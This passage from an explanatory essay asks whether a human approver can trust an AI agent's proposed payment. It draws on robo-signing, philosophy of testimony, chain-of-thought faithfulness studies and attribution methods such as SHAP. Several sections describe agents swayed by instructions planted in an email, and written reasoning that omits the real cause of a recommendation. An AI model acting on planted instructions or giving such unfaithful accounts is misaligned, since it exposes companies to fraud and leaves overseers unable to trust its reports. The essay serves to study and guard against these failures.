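A scandal in US mortgage lending shows that an institution's signature doesn't guarantee that anyone checked the document. In many states, a lender has to go to court to take a borrower's home, and it supports its case with an affidavit, a sworn statement in which an employee claims personal knowledge of facts such as the size of the debt. The Congressional Research Service's *"Robo-Signing" and Other Alleged Documentation Problems in Judicial and Nonjudicial Foreclosure Processes* defines "robo-signing" as having a small number of people sign large numbers of such documents. The practice became a national issue after the summer of 2010, when borrowers' lawyers questioned employees of GMAC Mortgage, JPMorgan Chase and Wells Fargo under oath.

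Jeffrey Stephan of GMAC testified that he signed 6,000 to 8,000 foreclosure documents a month, and possibly 10,000, according to ProPublica's *Read the Depositions That Sparked the Foreclosure Scandal*. Neither he nor his team verified the information in them. Thomas Cox, a retired lawyer working without pay for a Maine homeowner, had become suspicious when he found Stephan's name on several documents in one case. ABA Journal's *How 2 Pro Bono Lawyers Uncovered Robo Signer Halting Foreclosures* puts the time available at 1.5 minutes per document. That looks high for 10,000 documents a month, since a month of 40-hour weeks has about 10,400 minutes, or roughly one minute per document.

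Stephan would apparently have signed a false affidavit as readily as a true one, so his signature had a likelihood ratio of about 1. GMAC defended the affidavits on other grounds, calling the problem a procedural error in a statement in National Mortgage Professional's *GMAC Apologizes for Actions of Robo-Signer*. Employees had signed without a notary present and without direct personal knowledge, but the company believed the contents were accurate, and its internal review had so far found no factual misstatements.

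GMAC had an obvious interest in this conclusion. If it was nevertheless right, the affidavits were accurate because the company's loan records were accurate, and the affidavits would have been just as accurate without Stephan's signature. A judge who took the signature for a separate check on the records was mistaken, because Stephan would have sworn to any error in them.

The defects still led to a halt in foreclosures in 23 states. In February 2012 the federal government and 49 states announced a settlement worth about $25 billion with the five largest mortgage servicers, including GMAC's parent company, Ally. It required the servicers to base their affidavits on a real review of the borrower's file. The settlement also covered other abuses, so the sum does not measure the harm from the signatures alone.

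Stephan signed under his own name and under oath, and the affidavits stated what his signature was supposed to mean. He still did not check the figures. This is one case, from an industry under great pressure to handle a high volume of work, but it gives some reason to doubt that labels and legal liability alone will make companies check what their agents propose.

Beth Ann Cottrell of Chase gave a more interesting answer than Stephan. ProPublica quotes her as testifying that she had no personal knowledge of the documents she signed but had "personal knowledge that my staff has personal knowledge." Her answer sounds evasive and was a poor basis for an affidavit, but people know a great deal by relying on what others know, and some philosophers hold that they are right to do so.

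### The case for relying on a proven source

John Hardwig's *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) is the classic defence of knowledge at second hand. Together with later work on authority and on medical AI, it supports an argument that an approver can do without an explanation if the source is reliable enough:

1. A person can have good reason to believe a claim because an expert has good reasons for it, even if the person does not know those reasons.
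2. A person should follow someone else's direction where this leads to better decisions than acting on his or her own judgement.
3. Tests of a source's results can show that it is reliable, even if nobody can explain how it reaches them.
4. Tests have shown that this agent is reliable on payments like this one, and more reliable than the controller would be alone.
5. Therefore the controller can justifiably approve the payment without an explanation.

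Hardwig supports the first premise by pointing to research teams in physics, where no single member has the expertise to check every part of a joint result. If second-hand reasons did not count, nobody on the team would be entitled to believe its findings. A layperson who insists on judging the evidence independently will often end up with less well-founded beliefs than one who defers to experts.

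The chain of trust has to end with somebody who has the evidence. Cottrell's answer would be philosophically respectable if her staff had checked the loans, whereas Stephan's team had checked nothing. It is doubtful that a language model can have "good reasons" in Hardwig's sense, so defenders of the argument usually rely on the third premise and replace the expert's good reasons with a record of good results. Someone can accept Hardwig's view of human experts and still consistently reject that step.

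The second premise comes from Joseph Raz's account of authority in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). Raz holds that an authority is normally legitimate if people comply better with the reasons that already apply to them by following its directives than by weighing those reasons themselves. He adds that the directive replaces their own weighing rather than becoming one more reason to weigh. Raz was writing about people and institutions that issue commands, whereas an agent only recommends, but his test carries over fairly well. If the controller's hunches about wires are less accurate than the agent's proposals, a controller who acts on those hunches will refuse more good payments than bad ones.

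That last claim depends on the numbers. The controller may be less accurate overall but still good at spotting one kind of error. A controller who knows that a supplier went out of business last week should use that knowledge.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), Alex John London argues for the third premise. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone understood how it works, and they prescribe lithium for bipolar disorder although its mechanism is still uncertain. They have good grounds to do so because trials show that the drugs work. Doctors have also adopted treatments because of plausible explanations, only for trials to show that the treatments were useless or harmful. London concludes that for medical AI, tested accuracy in a well-defined use matters more than an explanation.

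Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma reach a similar position in *Who Is Afraid of Black Box Algorithms?* (2021). They base it on "computational reliabilism", the view that people are justified in believing the output of a computer process if the process gives trustworthy results most of the time. People can establish this from four kinds of evidence: tests of the software against its specification and against the world, tests of whether the results hold up when assumptions change, the history of similar systems, and the judgement of experts in the field. Durán and Jongsma also object that using a program to explain an algorithm only postpones the problem, because the program is another algorithm that people need grounds for trusting.

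However, they stop short of the conclusion in step 5. A doctor who is justified in believing an algorithm's result isn't automatically justified in acting on it, because treatment also depends on what the patient wants and what the doctor owes the patient. Similarly, a controller might accept that the agent matched the invoice correctly and still have a reason to hold the payment, such as a dispute with the supplier.

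The fourth premise is a factual claim, and often the hardest to establish. A drug trial compares outcomes across many patients who take the same substance, whereas an agent's record may come from an earlier version of the agent. It is also hard to find out whether many consequential decisions were right. If an insurer's agent recommends denying a claim and the claimant gives up, nobody may learn that the denial was wrong.

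### Knowledge without understanding

Alison Hills objects to relying on testimony in *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009). She accepts that testimony can pass on knowledge, so someone can learn from a trustworthy friend that an act is wrong. But understanding why it is wrong takes abilities that the friend cannot pass on in the same way. People who understand can follow an explanation, give one in their own words, and work out what would follow in a similar case where the reasons differ.

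The controller could likewise know from a reliable source's recommendation that the wire is due, but be unable to tell whether it would still be due if half the goods had arrived damaged. This matters if the facts change between the proposal and the payment, or if the board asks the controller to defend the decision. It also matters for later payments, because approving a hundred payments on trust doesn't make the controller any better at judging the next one.

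One reply is that an approver of a single payment needs a correct decision and can leave understanding to others. Hills thinks people should work out the reasons for themselves on moral questions, but she accepts taking a doctor's word on a medical one. Whether an invoice matches a contract seems closer to the medical question. The reply is weaker for decisions with a moral side, such as whether to deny an insurance claim from someone in hardship. The claimant may reasonably expect the approver to have weighed the reasons, and the fact that the system is usually right does not show that anyone did.

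An explanation from the agent may not be enough for the approver to understand the decision either. A controller can read the agent's reasons and repeat them to the board, yet not know how a changed fact would affect the decision. An approver who needs to understand the decision may learn more from the contract, given time to study it, than from the agent's explanation.

### When this case may be an exception

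Another objection is that average reliability does not show whether the case at hand is one of the failures. The earlier check leaves 2.1% of signed recommendations bad. Suppose that a tenth of all proposals are for new beneficiaries, and that 20% of these are bad before the check, compared with about 3.3% of the others, which keeps the overall figure at 5%. If the check works equally well on both groups, 9.2% of the signed proposals for new beneficiaries are bad, compared with 1.4% of the rest. The 2.1% average is correct, but it badly understates the risk of a wire to a new account.

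A defender of reliability can answer that the controller should use the record for the narrower group, which is right if that record is long enough. But narrower groups contain fewer cases. Suppose agent-recon-7 has made 300 proposals and all were sound. An agent with a true error rate of 1% would produce such a run about one time in twenty, so the record is decent evidence that the rate is below 1%. If only 12 of the 300 were for new beneficiaries, an agent that got 22% of such proposals wrong would still have about a one in twenty chance of getting all 12 right. The clean record is therefore weak evidence about payments to new beneficiaries, which carry the most risk. The calculation also treats errors as independent, which is wrong if an attacker chooses the timing.

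Raz answers the problem of exceptions differently, by distinguishing clear mistakes from large ones. In a long sum, the total may be off by thousands without anyone noticing until they repeat the addition, while a much smaller error can be obvious at a glance, as when the total is a whole number but exactly one of the figures is not. People can therefore defer to an authority in general and still reject its clear mistakes, because they can recognise these without going through all the reasoning again. A wire to a supplier the company has never dealt with might be a clear mistake in this sense, and the controller could see it without knowing anything about how the agent works.

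This seems the better reply, but it depends on what the controller can see. In Schrock's sample, the note "new beneficiary" marks the payment as unusual, while the hash of the account number would hide an obvious mistake. The reply also doesn't cover mistakes that are hard to spot, which a well-made fraud is designed to be. For these, the controller needs evidence about the specific payment, such as a phone call to the supplier.

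Deferring to a reliable agent also misleads other people who rely on the approval. Suppose the controller approves everything that agent-recon-7 proposes, for the sensible reason that it is nearly always right. The controller may make very few mistakes, but the approval now has a likelihood ratio of 1, as Stephan's signature did. An auditor or a bank that counts it as a second check on the payment is counting the agent's judgement twice. If the company removed the approval step, it would make the same payments somewhat faster and would know that nobody was checking them.

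## Whether the reasoning a model writes down is the reason for its recommendation

A controller who does not want to approve the wire on the agent's record alone could ask to see the agent's reasoning. Many language models now write out some reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Models trained to do this at length are called reasoning models. Whether the chain of thought explains what caused the proposal depends on how much of it the controller sees and how well it matches the process that produced the proposal. It looks like an explanation either way, because it comes before the proposal and seems to lead up to it.

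### Signed reasoning in Anthropic's API

Companies that build agents usually reach a model through an API, which lets their software send text to the provider and receive a reply. When Anthropic's model Claude reasons before replying, the API returns a "thinking block" with one field for readable text and another called the signature. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in early 2025, the readable field held the model's own reasoning. Anthropic described the signature as a cryptographic token that verified that Claude had generated the block. If Anthropic's safety systems flagged a passage, the API returned it encrypted.

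According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, customers of the current models can read only a summary of the reasoning, written by a different model, and no setting returns the full text. On most recent models, the API leaves out even the summary unless the developer asks for it. The signature field carries an encrypted copy of the full reasoning, which the customer's software sends back with its next request so that Claude can continue where it stopped, for example after looking up an invoice. AWS's *Thinking encryption* describes the same field for customers who use Claude through Amazon's cloud.

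Anthropic's API checks this signature when the block is sent back, and Anthropic tells customers in its documentation not to interpret the field, so the controller can't check it as an auditor would check an ordinary signature. The check establishes that the hidden reasoning came from Claude, but the controller still can't tell from it whether the summary on the screen represents that reasoning fairly.

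Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that the company hides the text of Claude's reasoning because competitors could use it to train their own models without permission (distillation), and because it may contain private information that would leak if somebody shared a transcript. These concerns are understandable, but they have nothing to do with helping an approver. Asking the agent to repeat its reasoning in the reply may not work, because several recent models can refuse.

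On its newest models, Anthropic also checks that everything before a thinking block (the standing instructions, the tools and the earlier messages) is the same as when Claude wrote the block. If anything differs, the request fails, unless the developer has chosen to have the API remove the reasoning instead. The check applies to every account on Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, and on four other models only to accounts opened since 31 August 2026. It ties the reasoning to its exact inputs, which anyone investigating whether the reasoning caused the recommendation would want. But the check is meant to stop people from editing a conversation so that Claude prints its hidden reasoning, and only Anthropic can run it.

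A log can also contain reasoning that the model didn't have when it made its proposal. Claude Opus 5.5 can't read thinking blocks from Claude Fable 5.1, so if an agent switches from Fable to Opus partway through a task, the API drops the earlier reasoning. Suppose Fable's thinking included a doubt about the supplier's new bank details, and Opus then proposed the wire. Opus would not have received that doubt unless it also appeared in an ordinary message, but a controller reading the summaries in order would see the doubt followed by the proposal and might well assume that the agent had resolved it.

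### What Google and OpenAI return

Google's arrangement is similar. *Gemini thinking*, which covers the Gemini 3 and 2.5 models, describes a "thought" step that always includes an encrypted signature and may include a summary. Developers have to turn summaries on, and even then some steps have none, for instance when the model did little reasoning.

Google's *Thought signatures* compares the signature to a "save state" from which the model resumes its reasoning after a tool returns a result. Requests to Gemini 3 models fail if they lack a required signature, but developers can override the check for tool calls that Google's API did not generate, such as calls carried over from another company's model. A conversation that the API accepts can therefore include steps that Gemini never took.

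OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API*, a guide for o3 and o4-mini, says that users see only a summary of the reasoning, "for safety", and that developers can receive encrypted content to pass back to the API. The full reasoning is available for gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download and run. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* says that the models OpenAI hosts will not, for now, offer the full reasoning through the Chat Completions interface.

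Summaries can also fail by accident. *'concise' reasoning summary returns null since March 27*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, reports that short summaries had started coming back empty. A reply confirmed the fault on several models, including GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. An approval screen built on those summaries would have shown the controller a blank, even though the model had presumably reasoned as before.

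A company that wants its approvers to see everything the model wrote can run an open-weight model such as gpt-oss itself. But it may have to give up a stronger hosted model, and an approver with 15 minutes may get little use from four pages of raw reasoning.

### From the summary to the right decision

Suppose agent-recon-7's full reasoning includes this line: "New account comes from the email only, not confirmed, but the sender's name matches." The summary reads: "Matched the invoice to the purchase order and applied the supplier's updated bank details." The summary is accurate, but it omits that the new account was not confirmed, which would make the controller call the supplier. Anthropic states that its summaries preserve the key ideas of the reasoning. That may be true, but a summary can still leave out a remark that is minor within four pages of reasoning but crucial to whether a person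 should approve.

Even the full text of the agent's reasoning may not match the computation that produced the proposal. The agent might write at length about the purchase order when it proposed the payment mainly because of an instruction hidden in the email. The controller could then read every word and still misunderstand why the agent made the proposal.

The proposal can also be wrong even when the written reasoning is a complete and accurate account of why the agent made it. If the agent treated a forged email as genuine and recorded that it relied on the email, the controller can at least see which source to check.

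Signing the summary would not repair any of these failures, since the line about the unconfirmed account would still be missing.

### The agent's note on the wire

The note in Schrock's sample wire, "Exceeds my single-action limit; new beneficiary", is a much shorter piece of stated reasoning. The draft calls it an "initiator attestation". The six triggers from which the agent has to pick one are:

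- irreversibility, where nobody can undo the action;
- magnitude, where the amount or scope is more than the agent should act on alone;
- uncertainty, where the agent's confidence in its own assessment is too low;
- novelty, where the action or the other party has no precedent in the agent's history;
- an authority gap, where nobody has given the agent the authority that the action needs;
- a policy rule, where a fixed rule requires approval and no other trigger fits.

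All six are reasons to involve a person, not reasons to pay. The sample note would be equally accurate if the company owed the supplier the money, if it had paid the same invoice last week, or if the supplier did not exist. "Uncertainty" is the most relevant to whether to pay, since it indicates that the agent has doubts.

The note may not identify what caused the escalation. The company's rule for large wires would have sent the payment to the controller whatever the agent thought of its size. The draft still requires the agent to choose "magnitude" where that trigger applies, and to name the rule in a separate field. This is sensible because the approver learns more from "magnitude" than from a rule number, but it means the headline reason may have made no difference to the outcome.

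The controller's signature covers the note and the payment details. The receipt therefore proves that the controller signed this stated reason, which could matter if the controller later claims to have received a different one. It does not prove that the reason is true. Schrock writes that the attestation is "not evidence of the initiator's internal state", and several of his rules follow from that. Policy software must not relax a threshold or skip an approver because of anything in the note, so that an agent cannot weaken the checks through its choice of words. Nobody may infer from a missing note that the agent considered the action routine. If two people have to approve, both must get the same note, since otherwise a dishonest approval service could give each approver a different reason and both signatures would still be valid.

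Schrock also advises companies to record the trigger and the rule rather than free text where a rule captures the reason, because an agent's notes can leak confidential details into records that people keep for years and share. This is good advice for privacy, but it leaves the controller with even less information.

### Testing faithfulness with a planted hint

An explanation is faithful to the degree that it reflects what produced the output. Faithfulness is different from plausibility, which a reader can judge directly. A model trained on business writing can produce plausible reasons for a payment whatever led it to propose the payment, so the controller can't count on an unfaithful explanation sounding wrong.

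Researchers have no list of true causes to compare an explanation with, so they create a cause themselves. The usual test goes as follows:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint added that points to a different answer, such as a remark that the user thinks it is C.
3. Keep the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer, since there the hint appears to have made the difference.
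4. Check how often the written reasoning in those cases acknowledges the hint.

Let $a_i$ be the model's answer to question $i$ without the hint, $b_i$ its answer with the hint, and $h_i$ the answer that the hint suggests. The cases that count are

$$S = \{\, i : a_i \neq h_i \ \text{ and } \ b_i = h_i \,\}$$

and the result is the share of $S$ in which the reasoning acknowledges the hint.

Suppose that 200 out of 1,000 answers switch to the hinted option, and the reasoning mentions the hint in 60 of those 200, or 30%. But a model's answers vary from run to run. If asking the same questions again with no hint moves 20 answers to those options, then about 20 of the 200 switches were probably due to chance, and it was accurate for their reasoning to leave out the hint. If all 60 mentions fall among the other 180 switches, the corrected rate is about 33%. The correction is small here, but it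 would be large for a weak hint that changed few answers.

An engineer could run the same test on a copy of agent-recon-7. Suppose the agent holds a payment because the delivery record is missing. The engineer replays the run with one more email in the inbox, saying that the finance director wants this supplier paid today. If the agent now proposes the payment, and its written reasoning cites only the invoice and the contract, the reasoning omits the email that changed the recommendation. A controller who relied on that reasoning would spend the 15 minutes checking the wrong documents.

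Failing the test is strong evidence about that case, because the researchers know that the hint mattered and can see that the text omits it. Passing is weaker evidence, because text that cites a planted hint as a reason may still omit influences that nobody planted, and the controller would care about those too.

The measured faithfulness rate also depends on what counts as an acknowledgement. A model might write "the user suggests C, but I will work it out independently" and then answer C. That text mentions the hint but denies its influence. Counting such answers as faithful gives a higher rate than counting them as unfaithful, so a single percentage means little without the rule used to classify them. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) is about this problem.

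### What researchers have found

In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) reported that models prompted to reason step by step sometimes gave explanations that didn't reflect the real reasons for their answers. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) studied models trained to reason at length in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, and that training had evidently not solved the problem. Providers have since replaced the models of that period.

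*Lie to Me* (2026), which reviews the earlier experiments, describes a comparison in which three reasoning models (QwQ-32B, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and DeepSeek-R1) were substantially more faithful than ordinary models. But the comparison used only one sort of hint, in which the user suggests an answer, and took all its questions from MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions. A user's suggestion is fairly easy to acknowledge, while an agent's inbox contains subtler influences, such as the order of the emails or the confident tone of one of them.

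The review also covers work on more natural settings, which found that unfaithful reasoning is frequent there too. That work distinguishes acknowledging an inserted hint from being faithful in general, which is broader and harder to measure. *Lie to Me* also reports that faithfulness depends on the combination of the model, the task and the structure of the reasoning. A company therefore can't look up a single faithfulness figure for the model behind agent-recon-7 and apply it to wire transfers.

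*Lie to Me* and *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) both study open-weight models, probably because outsiders can read everything these models write. If the summary of a hosted model's reasoning doesn't mention the hint, a researcher can't tell whether the model never wrote it or the summariser left it out. Providers can run the test on the full text, but their customers then have to trust the result.

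*Why Models Know But Don't Say* concerns the difference between what a model writes while thinking and what it writes in its answer. One can reflect the model's reasons more faithfully than the other. If approval software hides the thinking and displays only the explanation in the agent's final message, evidence that the thinking is faithful doesn't show that the explanation is.

### Whether the answer depends on the written steps

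Other tests change the reasoning instead of the question. *Lie to Me* describes experiments on Claude models in which researchers cut the reasoning short, inserted mistakes into it or rephrased it. If the model gives the same answer without the second half of its reasoning, the answer did not depend on that half. If somebody changes a subtotal from $1,400,000 to $1,900,000 and the final sum stays the same, the model was not adding up the figures it had written.

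*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) applies a test of this kind to 16 models. It measures necessity, which is how much the answer depends on the individual steps, and sufficiency, which is how often a single step is enough to recover the answer. If a model reaches its answer by working through the steps, necessity should be high and sufficiency low.

General-purpose models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus and DeepSeek-V3.2, scored below 18% on necessity, and the paper calls their reasoning "decorative". OpenAI's o4-mini, a reasoning model, scored 74–88% on necessity and at most 2% on sufficiency in five of six tasks. Visible thinking did not always help, though, as Grok-4 did worse with its reasoning mode than without it when judging whether a text was positive or negative.

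"Decorative" overstates the low figures, because low necessity shows that the model could have reached its answer without the step, but not that the step is false or that the model ignored it. A model hardly needs written steps to tell that a review is hostile, so removing them doesn't change its answer. Careful reasoning is also often redundant. If an agent confirms a payee from the contract and again from the delivery record, deleting either step leaves the proposal unchanged, but a reader may be better off with both.

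High necessity shows that the model used the reasoning it wrote down, which counts in o4-mini's favour, but the model may still have left out other things that influenced its answer. An agent might need each line of its arithmetic and never mention the email that led it to trust the new account. On a sixth task, medical exam questions, o4-mini's necessity was only 24%, so an insurer whose agent proposes to deny medical claims should be wary of figures from arithmetic problems.

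The crudest version of this test is to switch the reasoning off and see whether the answer changes, but customers of the newest models can't always do this. Anthropic does not allow it on Claude Opus 5.5 or Claude Fable 5.2, and OpenAI rejects requests to set GPT-6 Astra's reasoning effort to none. Customers can still run the hint test on the agent's proposals, because it requires control only over the inputs, but they would have to look for acknowledgement of the hint in a summary of the reasoning.

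### Whether a chain of thought is an explanation

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2025) states the sceptical position in its title. A model carries out an enormous number of calculations to produce each word, but the text records only the words. Training rewards text that people rate highly or that leads to correct answers, whether or not it describes those calculations, so the text can be misleading without any intent to deceive. The hint tests show that the text can omit influences on the answer, and the deletion tests show that the answer can stay the same when the steps that supposedly support it are removed. If a model can produce persuasive text whether or not it describes the cause of the recommendation, a reader can't tell from the text alone whether it does.

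The controller should therefore read the agent's reasoning as a set of claims about the payment. "Invoice 118 matches the contract" is true or false whether or not it influenced the recommendation, and the controller can check it by comparing the two documents. Even reasoning that didn't produce the recommendation can save time by pointing to relevant evidence. But it may also leave out something important, which a controller who checks only what the agent mentions will miss.

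Korbak and colleagues (2025) are more hopeful. Their paper *Chain of Thought Monitorability* describes readable reasoning as "a new and fragile opportunity" for AI safety. Von Arx, Deng and colleagues (2025), writing for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, take a similar view in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"*. The argument for this view is that a model can do only a limited amount of computation before it has to produce the next word. If a task needs more than that, the model has to carry its interim results forward in the written text, so the text has to contain information that the answer depends on.

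Suppose the $2,400,000 is what remains of 40 invoices after part payments, credits and two currency conversions. If the agent reliably gets such sums right with written steps and fails without them, then the final figure depends on its running totals, and an auditor who finds an error in one of them has probably found why the final figure is wrong. The results for o4-mini are consistent with this. Recalculating the steps is therefore worth an approver's effort when the task is hard enough to need them, provided that the approver has the steps and not a summary of them.

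The sceptics and the optimists are mostly talking about different parts of a decision. A model needs to write out its work to add up 40 invoices, but it can decide to believe an email about new bank details without writing anything down, and it may add a plausible reason afterwards. A fraudster would try to influence the decision about the email. The argument from difficulty therefore supports trusting the model's account of how it calculated the total much more than its account of why it accepted the payee.

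They also tend to have different readers in mind. Someone who monitors thousands of runs for signs of trouble benefits from reasoning that reveals a problem half the time, since half the problems is a good many. A controller has one payment to decide on. Suppose that 2% of an agent's proposals result from planted instructions, and that the reasoning mentions the instruction in half of those cases and never raises a false alarm. A mention then settles the matter, and the controller should refuse. If there is no mention, the chance that the proposal results from a planted instruction falls only from 2% to about 1%:

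$$\frac{0.02 \times 0.5}{0.02 \times 0.5 + 0.98} \approx 0.010$$

If the summariser drops one mention in five, the chance after a clean summary is about 1.2%. On these figures the summary is worth reading, but the controller would still need to call the supplier before approving a $2,400,000 wire to a new account.

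## What interpretability research can show about a single decision

An agent's written reasoning is poor evidence of why it accepted a new account, so an engineer has to study the model itself to find out. Interpretability research explains a model's outputs from its inputs and internal computation. For the wire, a good causal explanation would be that the agent got the new account from the supplier's email and took the sender's name as sufficient identification. An engineer can test each part by changing something, such as the sender's name, and checking whether the proposal changes as predicted.

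The controller could use this answer even though it omits most of what happened in the model, such as how the model recognised the message as a notice of new bank details. Any account of a large language model's decision has to be partial. Some simpler models can be explained in full, which makes it easier to see what the partial accounts lack.

### A credit score anyone can add up

Suppose a lender scores loan applicants on four items and approves anyone with at least 50 points. The table shows an invented applicant.

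| Item | Rule | Applicant | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time in current job | 4 points a year, at most 40 | 2 years | 8 |
| Share of credit limit in use | 40 points, less 1 for every 2% | 70% | 5 |
| Missed payments in the past two years | 30 points, less 15 for each | 1 | 15 |
| Savings | 1 point per $500, at most 20 | $6,000 | 12 |
| Total | | | 40 |

The lender refuses the loan because the total of 40 is below the required 50, and nothing else affected the decision. A loan officer can work out what would have changed it. The total would be 55 without the missed payment, or 50 with half the credit limit in use, and either would be enough. More savings alone would not, because savings earn at most 20 points, which would bring the total only to 48. The officer can also see what the score leaves out, such as a better job that starts next month.

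Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that courts, hospitals and lenders should use models of this sort, which people can read directly. One of her examples predicts whether a released prisoner will be arrested within three years. Each of its five lines adds or subtracts one point, and a table converts the total into a risk of arrest, such as 50% for one point and 73.1% for two. A machine-learning program chose the lines and the points.

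Rudin also compares COMPAS, a commercial risk score that American courts use, with three if-then rules based on age, sex and past offences. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors and its formula is secret, but it and the three rules made errors at similar rates on records from Broward County, Florida. The number of factors is also a drawback, because if clerks mistype 1% of the entries, more than half of the forms will contain a mistake.

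She criticizes the practice of keeping a complicated model and building a second, simpler model to explain it. She argues that the second model must be wrong somewhere, since if it matched the original everywhere, people could use it instead. Even where the two models' outputs match, the second may reach them for different reasons. For example, a rule that uses race could imitate quite well a score based on age and criminal record, because both are correlated with race in the data she has seen. Using that rule to explain the score would mean telling defendants that their race had counted against them, even though the original model never used race.

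This argument is strong against imitations of a whole model but weaker against a claim about a single decision. The claim "Without the email, the agent would have proposed the old account" can be exactly true even though nobody could use it to run a payment system.

Rudin's case for simple models also rests mainly on data in tables with meaningful columns, and a scorecard can't interpret emails. But a company could have the language model extract facts from the documents (the amount, the payee, whether the goods arrived) and use a scorecard to decide whether to propose payment. The decision would then have a complete explanation, and the controller could check each extracted fact against its document.

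A complete explanation of a decision does not justify it. Rudin mentions a 1928 scoring system for predicting which offenders would break the terms of their release. It counted being a "ne'er do well" or a "recent immigrant" against an offender. Anyone could see exactly how an offender got his score, which made the points easy to challenge but did not make them fair.

### Dividing a decision among its inputs

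A complicated model has no list of points showing how much each input counted towards a decision. Feature attribution methods try to supply one afterwards by giving each input a number for its contribution to a single output. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, a widely used method that borrows a rule from game theory for dividing what a group achieves together among its members.

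SHAP starts from the model's average output, which is the best guess before anyone knows anything about the case. It then reveals the inputs one at a time and credits each with the change it makes to the expected output. The change can depend on the order, so SHAP averages over all possible orders. Let $F$ be the set of inputs and $v(S)$ the expected output when only the inputs in $S$ are known. The value for input $i$ is

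$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\left[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\right]$$

where the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the inputs in $S$ come before $i$.

If the four items on the scorecard vary independently of each other, the order makes no difference, and each value is the applicant's points for that item minus the average applicant's points. Suppose the averages are 24, 20, 24 and 8. The values are then −16 for the job, −15 for credit use, −9 for the missed payment and +4 for savings. They add up to −36, which is this applicant's score of 40 minus the average score of 76.

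Even here the list is easy to misread. The missed payment comes third, yet the lender would have approved the loan without it.

Inputs that work only in combination cause more trouble. Take again the case in which agent-recon-7 proposes a new account only if an email announces new bank details ($E$) and the sender's name matches a known supplier ($N$). Its output is 1 if it proposes the new account and 0 otherwise. Suppose that 10% of past payments came with such an email, that the name matched in 80%, and that the two were independent. Then $v(\varnothing) = 0.08$, $v(\{E\}) = 0.8$, $v(\{N\}) = 0.1$ and $v(\{E,N\}) = 1$. There are two possible orders, so

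$$\phi_E = \tfrac12(0.80 - 0.08) + \tfrac12(1 - 0.10) = 0.81$$

$$\phi_N = \tfrac12(0.10 - 0.08) + \tfrac12(1 - 0.80) = 0.11$$

The agent would have kept to the old account without the sender's name, but a controller who reads "sender's name: 0.11" may well conclude that the name hardly mattered. The figures also depend on the comparison group. If each condition had held in half of past payments, the email and the name would each get 0.375, even with the same agent, email and proposal.

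Lundberg and Lee prove that only one way of adding up contributions has three reasonable properties. The contributions sum to the model's output, an absent input gets nothing, and an input never loses credit when a change to the model makes it matter more. The proof determines how to divide the credit only after somebody chooses $v$, which means deciding what the model would have done with an input missing. Calculating the contributions exactly also takes a lot of computation, because an agent that has read 40 documents has about 1.1 trillion subsets of them to consider. In practice, programs estimate the contributions from a sample.

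### Why two methods can give opposite answers

Some attribution methods use the gradient, which is how much the output would rise if an input rose slightly. For the applicant's two years in the job, the gradient is +4 points a year. Another method multiplies the gradient by the input and gives +8. SHAP gives −16. All three figures are correct: another year would add 4 points, the two years so far have added 8, and the average applicant gets 16 more points for time in the job. But an approval screen using SHAP would show the job as the main reason for refusal, while one using either of the other methods would show it as counting in the applicant's favour.

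In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation methods at work. Of these, 21 said they had often seen different methods give conflicting explanations of the same prediction. One recalled a loan refusal in which one explanation showed a past bankruptcy counting towards refusal and another showed it counting against refusal.

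The researchers then compared six methods on several kinds of data. On models trained on criminal records and on credit applications, the plain gradient agreed closely with a version that averages over slightly altered inputs, and gradient-times-input agreed closely with Integrated Gradients. The methods in one pair disagreed strongly with those in the other. The job example suggests why. For a simple sum of points, both methods in the first pair give 4 and both in the second give 8 (if Integrated Gradients starts from zero). Much of the disagreement may therefore come from methods that measure different things under the same name.

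Explanation methods agreed less on text than on tables. On a model that sorted news stories by topic, most pairs of methods put fewer than a tenth of the 11 most important words in the same position. On images, however, two of the methods agreed well, with a rank correlation of 0.90. All of these models are much smaller than the ones behind today's agents. The researchers found signs that disagreement grows with the complexity of the model and the number of inputs, so it may be worse for an agent that reads a long inbox.

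They also showed practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to choose. A controller with no training in statistics would presumably do no better.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training the model itself so that explanation methods agree more about it, with an adjustable level of agreement. Agreement helps whoever reads the explanations, but two methods can agree and both leave out the combination of factors that mattered.

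A list of the inputs that influenced an agent doesn't give the approver a reason to act, even if the list is undisputed. An attribution of 0.81 to the supplier's email measures how much the email influenced the agent, and a forged email with the same text would get the same score. Rudin gives an example from image recognition, in which a map of the regions a network used as evidence for a husky looked almost the same as the map for a flute. Such a map shows which parts of the image the network used, but not how it interpreted them.

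### Tracing the steps inside a language model

SHAP relates outputs to inputs and ignores everything in between. Researchers at Anthropic have tried to map the steps in between with attribution graphs, which Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe in detail. A language model reads text as tokens (words or parts of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Attention layers move information from one token to another, and the layers between them process the information at each token with artificial neurons. A single neuron typically responds to many unrelated things, so a list of active neurons explains very little. The method gets around this as follows:

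1. The researchers train a replacement for the neurons. It consists of "features", of which only a few are active at a time, and which often correspond to something a person can name, such as Texas.
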